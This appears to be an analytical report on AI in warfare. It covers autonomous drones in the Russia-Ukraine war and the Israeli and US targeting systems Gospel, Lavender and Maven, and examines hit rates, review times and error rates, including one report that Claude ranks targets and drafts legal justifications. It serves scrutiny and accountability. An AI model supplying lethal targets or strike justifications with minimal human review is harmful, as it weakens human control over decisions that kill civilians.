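CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found that AI performed separate functions, such as recognising a vehicle or steering a drone over the last stretch, but that no weapon normally found, selected and attacked targets by itself. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Bondar, who wrote the study and once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment".

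That June, Stepanenko of ISW similarly concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. But she also described a new Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator approving the strike. The drones flew in groups of two to six and had coloured wings so that they could recognise one another. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.

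Both statements can be true, because "at scale" depends on what the number is compared with. Fifty drones a day is 1,500 a month, which is a lot for a weapon that might be choosing its own targets. But Ukraine alone was building more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024, so 50 is less than 1 per cent of its daily output.

That month, Ukraine also said the drones that hit Russian aircraft had used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, which excerpts a Business Insider story. "Find" could mean that the software only kept the drone heading towards an aircraft a pilot had already picked, which is terminal guidance, or that it searched for another aircraft, in which case the drone chose its target.

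Terminal guidance spread quickly in the following months. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2, a cheap Russian drone built from foam and plywood, in September 2025. By the time she wrote, all mass-produced Molniyas had basic AI. The operator picks and locks the target, and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background but cannot distinguish a tank from a bus.

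### Drones without antennas

Wreckage provides the best public evidence that some Russian drones are now fully autonomous. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded" one such weapon, the V2U. Its warhead, computer and visual markings match those of the drone ISW had described. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have sent commands. Those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, but they had a camera and a computer able to run image-recognition software.

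The lack of a radio is unusually good evidence that a drone was operating autonomously, because nobody could have approved a target by radio during the flight. It is weaker evidence about who chose the target, because the drone could have flown to coordinates entered before launch, or a pilot could have steered it through a fibre-optic cable. An investigator has to rule out both.

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones used in the attack had no antennas and carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, according to Kramer (2026) in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The data was not encrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone used to stay on course,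 and code for the objects it was trained to attack, such as propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) adds that about six drones flew together and that none transmitted radio signals.

The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need to recognise a propane tank. But Meduza notes that Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones, which had failed to explode, and that the wreck of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but the claims about the code and the missing radio signals come from experts and officials on one side of the war.

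The attack was also less autonomous than "fully autonomous" suggests, because Russian operators sent the drone to that petrol station and its software selected what to hit there. A coder would record that people chose the target if the station counts as the target, or that the software selected it if the tank does. The second answer fits the ICRC's definition better because nobody picked the tank, but the operators still limited the choice to one small site.

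According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. A human pilot could have made the same error. If the Ukrainian account is right, the case reaches the top of the ladder, but it is still poor evidence about how well such software tells civilians from soldiers, because the deaths did not result from the software mistaking the victims for something else.

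### The reported test near Bakhmut

Another claim had appeared a few weeks earlier. In a secret test in 2024, Ukraine reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to attack whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported that they killed two Russian soldiers. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported the losses as several soldiers and a truck.

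Many outlets reported the story, but their accounts trace back to one New Scientist article by Matthew Sparkes. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the article to 10 June 2026. Sparkes' source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

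Kokhanovskyy said the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video. Nobody could therefore have confirmed a target or watched the deaths through the drones' cameras, so anyone who wanted to know the result had to find out another way, such as by sending a second drone to look.

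Some later reports stated the claim with more certainty, but they repeated one man's account and added no evidence. On 11 June, the day after the article came out, the OECD's incident monitor created an entry, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), whose machine-written summary calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. In August, Small Wars Journal still wrote "if confirmed", and noted that Ukraine's government had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to.

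Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible but unconfirmed. He named the place, the number of drones and the procedure, and he described something that Ukraine's rules prohibit, which are reasons to take him seriously. He also has an interest in the story, because he builds autonomous drones and wants those rules changed. His account covers every rung of the ladder, but it is testimony from one person, given two years after the event.

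If he is right, the test took place before CSIS interviewed dozens of people and found no such weapon. A single secret test would not contradict a finding about normal practice, but it would show that good access to an army and its suppliers is not enough to rule out occasional use.

### Hornets and operators' accounts

We can learn little from small tests about how most AI drones work in 2026. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes, cites a defence source who told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia over the previous three months, or about 110 a day. Most of those strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". The Hornet is an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, and Janes' reference guide lists autonomous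 detection, tracking and engagement of targets among its functions.

Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that Ukraine fires the weapon in large numbers and usually turns its AI on, although it comes from one unnamed source. It doesn't show whether the AI chooses the targets. "Targeting" could mean that the software finds a lorry and attacks it on its own, or that an operator approves the attack first.

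Official statements support the second meaning. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* states that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. Інше ТВ's *Розумна зброя* (2026) carried the ministry's announcement on 18 August, two weeks before Janes published its figure. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, so the ministry's statement cannot hold for every attack.

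An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said he saw AI being used to select and recognise targets in practically every video Ukrainian units showed of long-range drone strikes on Russian logistics. Such videos are weak evidence of autonomous attacks, because a box drawn around a lorry shows that software detected it but not whether a person then approved the strike.

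VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse in the village of Borysivka by a pilot called Lipa and a navigator called Bober. Russian jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. Their third was a Bumblebee, made by the same company as the Hornet. Bober compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the target, then Lipa locked onto it and handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost its connection near the ground but continued and hit the outer wall. The crew chose the target, and the drone used terminal guidance to reach it. Another drone filmed the attack, and its video would let an outsider check the impact. According to the manufacturer's documents, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

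Another account suggests a smaller role for human judgment. In Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), a speaker says that you may not even see the target yourself, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a small square. If the operator then approves the marked target, a record of the attack would show that a person confirmed it, even though that person mainly confirmed that the software had found something.

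### What the hit rates measure

The most widely quoted figures on AI drones in Ukraine come from a CSIS study of March 2025. According to the study, autonomous navigation, including on the final approach to the target, raised the rate of successful attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The figures don't fit together exactly. CSIS also says that success became three to four times more likely, which is right if the old rate was 20 per cent. If the old rate was 10 per cent, it became at least seven times more likely. Needing eight or nine drones per target implies an old rate of about 11 to 13 per cent. These look like rounded estimates from people with different experiences, as one would expect from interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who also sell the software.

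Other sources give different baselines. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, estimates that hit rates rise from 30 to 50 per cent without AI to around 80 per cent with it. On his figures, AI makes a hit roughly 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely. Both accounts give similar hit rates with AI, so the estimated benefit depends mostly on the hit rate assumed for ordinary drones, which varies with jamming and the pilot's skill.

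A Ukrainian manufacturer was much less impressed. According to Stepanenko, he told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked poorly on the small drones used near the front. Crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target for the software to lock on, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. Guidance worked better on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

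His complaint suggests one way a high success rate could mislead. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming brings down 40 before they can lock on, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The hit rate is 75 per cent among drones that locked on but 45 per cent among all those launched. CSIS's phrase, "target engagement success rate", could describe either figure.

The definition of a hit also matters. CSIS notes that precision is not very high and Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. A near miss may be enough against soldiers in the open but useless against a tank, and it may also kill someone in a neighbouring house.

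The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, published in April 2026, uses the CSIS rates as evidence of what AI is "already" achieving. CSIS had published those rates 13 months earlier, and jamming, decoys and software could all have changed in that time.

Even a perfectly measured hit rate would not show how often drones attack the wrong targets, because a hit means only that the drone reached the target a person or program had chosen. If an operator mistakes a farmer's van for a military one and the drone destroys it, the attack counts as a hit.

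A higher hit rate could reduce or increase harm to civilians, depending on how an army uses the improvement. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, of which 15 per cent hit. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 4 per cent of the targets it hits are the wrong ones and 1 per cent of misses harm a civilian. Guidance then raises the hit rate to 75 per cent.

| Case | Drones launched | Hits | Hits on wrong targets | Misses | Misses that harm civilians | Total harmful strikes |
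|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1,000 | 150 | 6 | 850 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Guidance, same number of hits | 200 | 150 | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Guidance, same number of drones | 1,000 | 750 | 30 | 250 | 2.5 | 32.5 |

If the army stops at the same 150 hits, harmful strikes fall by more than half because far fewer drones go astray. This supports reducing error, and Kramer reports that some experts go further, arguing that armies should be required to put AI in weapons because a bomb or shell cannot identify what it is about to hit. But if the army keeps launching 1,000 drones, harmful strikes more than double, even though the software has made no new kind of mistake.

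The second outcome looks more likely in Ukraine. Both armies are short of ways to strike each other, and neither has much reason to leave working drones in storage. Ukraine's ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI. The table uses a fixed 4 per cent share of wrong targets, but that share could change too. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. Less experienced operators might choose worse targets, or they might choose better ones because controlling the drone takes less of their attention.

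The UN's monthly counts of civilians hit by short-range drones cannot settle this, because they do not separate drones with guidance from those without.

### Counting attacks that nobody confirmed

A more useful measure would be the share of attacks in which no person confirmed the target. It would show whether targeting by humans is disappearing, as McAuliffe (2026) fears in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*. It would also avoid the argument over which drones count as "autonomous", because it measures what people did in each attack.

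"Confirmed" should be defined strictly. A workable definition is that a person saw the particular object or people and approved the attack before the weapon committed to it. Lipa and Bober's attack meets this definition, but the Bakhmut test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, does not. At Zaporizhzhia the operators approved a place but not the tank, so the record needs a third category for attacks in which a person chose only the site or the type of target. Without it, two monitors could classify the same attack in opposite ways.

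Attacks on missiles and drones would have to be counted separately from attacks on people, vehicles and buildings, because interceptions from a few busy nights of air defence could outnumber all the other attacks. Kokhanovskyy, for example, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. The measure would also have to include both the number of attacks and the share, because the share can fall while the number rises.

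Armies and their suppliers hold the data. In Ukraine, much of it passes through DELTA, the army's combat information system, which has a module for drone video. Ukraine's defence ministry has compiled five million labelled battlefield images, mostly from DELTA, to train AI for drones. It has also given more than 100 companies access to a second dataset, which focuses on intercepting aerial targets. If the ministry told auditors how many attacks went unconfirmed, it would reveal much less than it already shares with those companies.

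Attacks without a data link would be missing from the video, but units could count them at launch. When a crew launches a drone that cannot receive commands and is programmed to search for targets, the crew already knows that nobody will confirm what it hits. The Hornet's maker developed the AI in-house and may know which functions its customers can switch on, but that would not show which ones they used.

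Nobody outside Russia can expect similar records from its army. Ukrainian investigators could instead publish how many recovered V2Us and Molniyas they have examined and how many of those had no way of receiving commands. This would give only a rough estimate, because a drone that found its target and detonated leaves much less to examine than one that crashed, failed to explode or was shot down.

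## AI targeting systems: volume, speed and human review

The Israeli and US militaries both use decision-support systems that propose targets, and both say that people make the decisions. Outsiders cannot observe those decisions, so they try to judge them from the number of targets and the time spent on human review, in which a person checks a proposed target before the attack.

### From data to a proposed target

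The Gospel, an Israeli AI system, mostly recommends buildings and other sites as targets. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) describes it as the last in a chain of programs. The earlier ones gather and classify intelligence, probably including phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and readings from seismic sensors. The Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on to the forces. Commanders on the ground can receive targets through an app on their phones.

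According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel's recommendations include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian buildings, which intelligence analysts have told reporters the army hits to shock residents into pressuring Hamas. A count of the Gospel's targets may therefore combine tunnels and family homes in one total.

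Lavender proposes people as targets. The fullest account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an Israeli investigation based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that the software scores almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. It learns from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then finds people who resemble them. The commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch that developed the Gospel, described a very similar machine in a 2021 book. In his description, a person's score rises if, for example, they are in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or change phones every few months.

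Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". The algorithm learns from a group of people the military has marked as militants and a much larger group nobody has classified. Without a list of confirmed civilians, it is hard to measure how often the software flags a civilian by mistake. The Gospel had a related problem in 2021. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which studied that year's war, found that the Israeli military had not kept records of the targets its analysts rejected, so the software had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of what analysts had ruled out.

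People decide who counts as a militant in Lavender's training data and set the score above which someone becomes a potential target. According to +972's sources, officers briefly checked a potential target, then entered the person into tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the target seemed to have come home. The officers also had to consider how many civilians the strike would kill.

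The US Maven Smart System covers more of the targeting cycle. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Computer-vision software finds possible targets in satellite images and drone video and draws a yellow box around each. A user can check the label, select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, says that in the army exercises that shaped the system, the strike also needed approval from the chain of command.

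Sources disagree about what Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, does in Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps the system's other parts work together and does not recommend targets. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. If Military Times is right, the same system supplies both the target and part of the argument for striking it, which a reviewer is supposed to test.

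Defense One also describes how the US military plans a strike, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of buildings, such as schools, that forces must not hit. A weapons specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven shortens some of these steps. US policy still requires people to select every target, but a planner could satisfy that rule by studying a file for an hour or by accepting the top entry in a ranked list.

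### What the volume figures count

Staff or software propose, or "generate", a target, someone with authority approves it, and forces strike it. The totals at these stages can differ greatly because approvers reject some targets and other targets move before forces can attack them. News reports often don't distinguish between these stages.

The best-known comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. During the war of May 2021, its new Targeting Directorate generated 100 a day, 730 times the earlier rate, and forces attacked half of them.

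Software does not account for all of that rise. Kochavi compared ordinary years with a war, and an Israeli intelligence officer quoted by The Times of Israel said that in war the enemy "behaves differently and creates new opportunities". The directorate also had hundreds of staff. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that a group of 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. The directorate's 100 targets a day would be 300 to 600 times that group's output, but only 20 to 40 times as much per person if the directorate had 300 people.

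The Gospel also did not generate all of the directorate's targets. At 100 a day, it would have generated about 1,100 in the 11-day war of 2021. Brumfiel reports that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war (13 per cent) came from the Gospel.

The figure of 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war that began in October 2023 shows how reports can confuse identifying targets with striking them. The headline of Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* says 12,000 targets were "identified", but the article says that the directorate had tripled its list, "striking over 12,000 targets". The Times of Israel separates the two, reporting that the military had identified some 1,200 new targets since its ground offensive began the week before and had struck more than 12,000 since the start of the war. Other official totals are consistent with 12,000 being the number struck. The military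 said it had struck 11,000 targets by 1 November, according to Malay Mail's *Israeli army says it hit 11,000 Gaza ‘terror targets’ since war’s start* (2023), and 15,000 by 10 November, according to the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023).

The 12,000 figure is the Israeli military's own count of all the targets it struck, not the number that an AI system generated. That is about 444 a day, roughly three times the 150 a day that the directorate produced on average, according to *Seek and destroy*. The military had several thousand targets on file when the war began, which would explain much of the difference.

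Later official figures are harder to reconcile. The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) says that by 2 April 2024 the military had struck about 32,000 targets in Gaza from the air, and that its target centre had marked more than 3,600 as potential threats during the war. At 150 a day, the centre would have reached 3,600 in 24 days, but this was day 179 of the war. Lavender alone had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, according to +972's sources. These numbers cannot all be counts of the same thing, and the military does not explain what "marked" means.

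The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The figure spread through a *Washington Post* story, which The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) repeats. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, says that Maven suggested "hundreds" of targets. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* applies the larger figure to Maven's output, saying that it produced more than 1,000 "strike options". If The Decoder's version is correct, Maven may have suggested fewer targets than US forces struck, and the rest came from elsewhere.

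CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But intelligence staff can fill a target database for years before a war, so the total partly reflects that preparation. Vision of Humanity, citing Central Command, reports more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April. That leaves about 12,000 over the 40 days after the first, or about 300 a day. The same military with the same software was striking at less than a third of its first-day rate, perhaps because it had used up its prepared targets.

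The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). Both figures measure capacity, not how many targets staff actually reviewed on any day.

| | Generated | Approved | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, May 2021 | 100 a day | No figure | 1,500 in the whole war |
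| Gaza, first 27 days of the 2023 war | About 150 a day | No figure | More than 12,000 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | "Hundreds" by Maven | No figure | More than 1,000 |

The number approved, together with the number turned down, would reveal the most about human review. The public figures include neither.

### How long a person has for each target

The average review time per target is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of targets. If 20 reviewers are on duty for 24 hours and have 1,000 targets to check, they have 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes between them, or 28.8 person-minutes per target.

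In US exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. With 2,000 people, the same calculation gives 48 hours per target. Staff would have spent much of that time collecting data, so checking time has fallen less sharply than staff numbers.

The result depends on details that no military publishes. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes 60 people if each works eight hours. With only 20 people in total, each working eight hours, the average falls to 9.6 minutes per target. If reviewers reject half of what they see, they must look at 2,000 targets to approve 1,000, which halves the original figure to 14.4 minutes. With 20 people always on duty and Manson's 5,000 targets a day, the average would be under six minutes. Staff might also spend two minutes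 on a runway and several hours on a building in a crowded street, which an average doesn't show.

The 28.8 minutes in the example is 86 times as long as the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. The 20-second figure comes from an officer whom +972 calls "B.", who was describing one stage of the war. He was checking that the person was a man, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He could often tell from a recording of the person's voice.

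However, the two numbers do not cover the same work. B.'s 20 seconds covered one check, and considering the likely civilian deaths was a separate step. The 28.8 minutes would have to cover everything the reviewers do.

B. also said that he did "dozens" of these checks a day. Sixty checks at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, so the number of targets does not by itself explain why he spent so little time on each. He and others said that once the army had approved the general use of Lavender, its policy no longer required officers to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had flagged someone. Twenty reviewers working day and night would have needed 37 days to give all 37,000 people 28.8 minutes each. At 20 seconds each, they would have needed just over ten hours.

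The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 that its systems are "auxiliary tools" for officers, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under military directives and international law. It also said it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack individually. The Washington Times (2024) reported a broader denial, that the military does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives.

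The broader denial is hard to believe, because in a 2023 lecture the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, and said it had helped to find commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the military's account of its procedure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts partly compatible. In both, software does the initial screening and a person approves the result, but they differ on whether anyone does a proper analysis in between.

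The officers' testimony deserves considerable weight, because several people with first-hand experience described the same practice and some of them defended it. But the officers are anonymous, and the 20-second figure comes from B.'s description of his own work on alleged junior militants. The timing is also unclear, since one source said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, while others said the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check such claims unless the military gives access to its systems. The 20-second figure is credible evidence about some targets in one period, but it does not measure how Israel reviews targets in general.

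### What the error rates measure

Lavender's reported error rate is 10 per cent. According to +972, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found that it was right about 90 per cent of them. The 90 per cent figure is the software's precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct. It does not measure how many militants the software missed or how often it would flag a civilian.

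Sampling error is a minor problem, since the margin for 300 people would be between three and four percentage points either way. The unclear definition of a correct identification is a bigger problem. +972 describes the 90 per cent as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, but says elsewhere that the other 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

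The sample also tested the software at one threshold, but the threshold changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. If 10 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were misidentified, and a lower threshold added 17,000 people of whom 30 per cent were misidentified, the list would contain 7,100 errors among 37,000 people. The error rate would rise from 10 to 19 per cent without any change to the software.

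The test may have missed some mistakes, because checking whether a name belongs to a Hamas member would not show who was carrying his phone weeks later. B. said that a common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed the house of whoever now held it.

Maven's accuracy figure measures how often it identifies objects correctly. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. According to Tech Brew, the test covered matters such as telling a truck from a tree. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the truck is military or who is inside a building. Staff and other intelligence also come between a label and a strike, so an error doesn't necessarily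 lead to a wrongful strike. The figure therefore does not mean that 40 per cent of Maven's targets are wrong, and it can't be compared with Lavender's 90 per cent. It is also old, and CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

An accuracy figure can be especially misleading when software searches a whole population for a small group. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 people are fighters, and a system correctly classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of everyone else. It flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters, but also 9,900 of the 99,000 others. Only about 8 per cent of the 10,800 people flagged are fighters.

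This is the base-rate effect. The system is equally accurate in every row below, and only the share of fighters in the population changes.

| Fighters in the population | Fighters flagged, per 100,000 people | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |

If a developer tested the system on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, 90 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters. If an army then used it on a whole city, where civilians far outnumber fighters, 92 per cent of the people flagged could be civilians. A brief check might not help much. For example, if half of the 9,900 people wrongly flagged were women and all the fighters were men, checking only each person's sex would raise the share of fighters on the list from 8 to just 15 per cent.

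The 8 per cent is not an estimate for Lavender, for which the highest reported figure is 37,000 people marked. A system that wrongly flagged one civilian in ten would have marked more than 200,000 people in Gaza. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 people, or about 0.16 per cent of those it should not have flagged. If that rate rose to 1 per cent while the number of correctly flagged people stayed the same, it would wrongly flag about 22,700 people, and the share of correct names would fall from 90 to about 60 per cent.

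### Does speed make attacks more dangerous?

Critics of fast targeting worry most that people will accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, which is called over-reliance or automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites studies, some on military uses, which found that people can keep trusting automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Wood and colleagues point to research on a related habit, action bias, which is the tendency to act rather than wait. Mimran and Khlaaf both expect time pressure to make over-reliance worse.

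B.'s account suggests how such a habit forms. Officers checked more thoroughly at first, then reduced the check when the software kept "getting it right". This response is natural, but it is part of the danger. If nine out of ten recommendations are correct, a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right and may never learn about the mistakes.

Software's confidence ratings can also exceed its accuracy. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 per cent. A reviewer with little time might reasonably decide that a target marked "90 per cent" needs no further checking.

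Manson believes that the US military's ability to cross-check targets is also eroding. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are informed judgements, but none of them measures how often reviewers approve wrong targets from the Gospel, Lavender or Maven.

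Defenders of the software reply that it reduces the time spent gathering data, not the time spent analysing it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that needed ten hours of work got 18 minutes of analysis. If software did nine-tenths of the data collection, the job would take about an hour and a quarter, and staff could work almost eight times as fast with the same analysis time per target. If they doubled the analysis to 36 minutes, they could still work more than six times as fast.

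Without software, people never look at much of the data. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of its images. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said computer vision helped its analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*). Some of those extra images could show that a target file is out of date, but the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes analysts caught. CSET argues that suitable decision-support software could speed up ammunition supply and the planning of air sorties while keeping quality and human judgement, but this is a forecast.

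People also make errors, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software and people might do best as checks on each other. On the 2024 figures, Maven was wrong about 40 per cent of objects and analysts about 16 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 6.4 per cent. But one would be right and the other wrong about 43 per cent of objects, and someone would have to settle those cases. The errors also stop being independent if the analyst sees the software's label before forming a view, and showing a yellow box on the screen encourages this.

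The time that AI saves can go into checking targets or into producing more of them, so both sides could be right. In Gaza, by the officers' account, it went into producing more targets. B. said that commanders shouted for more, and another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. There is less evidence about the United States, but it suggests a similar pattern. Military Times reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one shortly before the war in Iran.

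The number of targets struck per day depends on how many targets were ready beforehand and how many people were checking them, so it is weak evidence that each attack has become more dangerous. Defense One cites the strike on the school in Minab as a sign that targets were being struck faster than people could check them. But the outdated record behind that strike could have been corrected years earlier, so haste on the day is not the only possible explanation. The total harm still grows with the number of strikes.

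A very short review is stronger evidence of risk, but how strong depends on the target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged. A reviewer may need only seconds to confirm that a target is a runway, but no one can establish in 20 seconds that a man with a suspicious pattern of phone calls is a fighter, unless someone else has already investigated him.

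### Records that would decide it

The most useful missing number is the rejection rate, the share of proposed targets that reviewers turn down. If software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject only ten, they have approved at least 90 wrong targets, whatever the official procedure requires. A higher rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers who reject 100 may have caught every error or may have rejected 100 correct targets and approved all the wrong ones.

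Review logs would help tell these apart. A useful log would record when a reviewer opened a file, which evidence they looked at, what they decided and how many people were on duty. For software like Lavender, it would also need to include the threshold in force that day. Users of Maven check labels and order strikes on the same screen, so the system could record much of this automatically. Logs have limits, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

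Someone also has to check which decisions were correct. A second team could re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected targets, using the raw intelligence and without seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's decision. If the second team rejected many targets that the first reviewer had approved in seconds, that would be strong evidence that the first review was not thorough enough. Near-total agreement would make the short reviews much easier to defend.

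Militaries could use an exercise to test whether reviewers rely too much on the software. They would mix 50 files with known errors into a normal day's work, show reviewers the software's recommendation for each file, and count how many errors they caught. They would then repeat the test with a matched set of files and no recommendations. If reviewers caught 15 errors with the recommendations and 40 without them, the software would be making them worse at catching errors. Militaries could publish both counts without revealing any real targets.

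## Civilian harm before and after AI is introduced

Outsiders can't see how well a military's staff review targets, but they can count civilian deaths. If targeting software makes attacks safer or more dangerous for civilians, the number killed per strike should change after an army adopts it. Airwars has made this before-and-after comparison for American strikes in Somalia. The comparison depends on accurate death counts, and for Somalia the highest independent count is 28 times the official one.

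### How monitors count the dead

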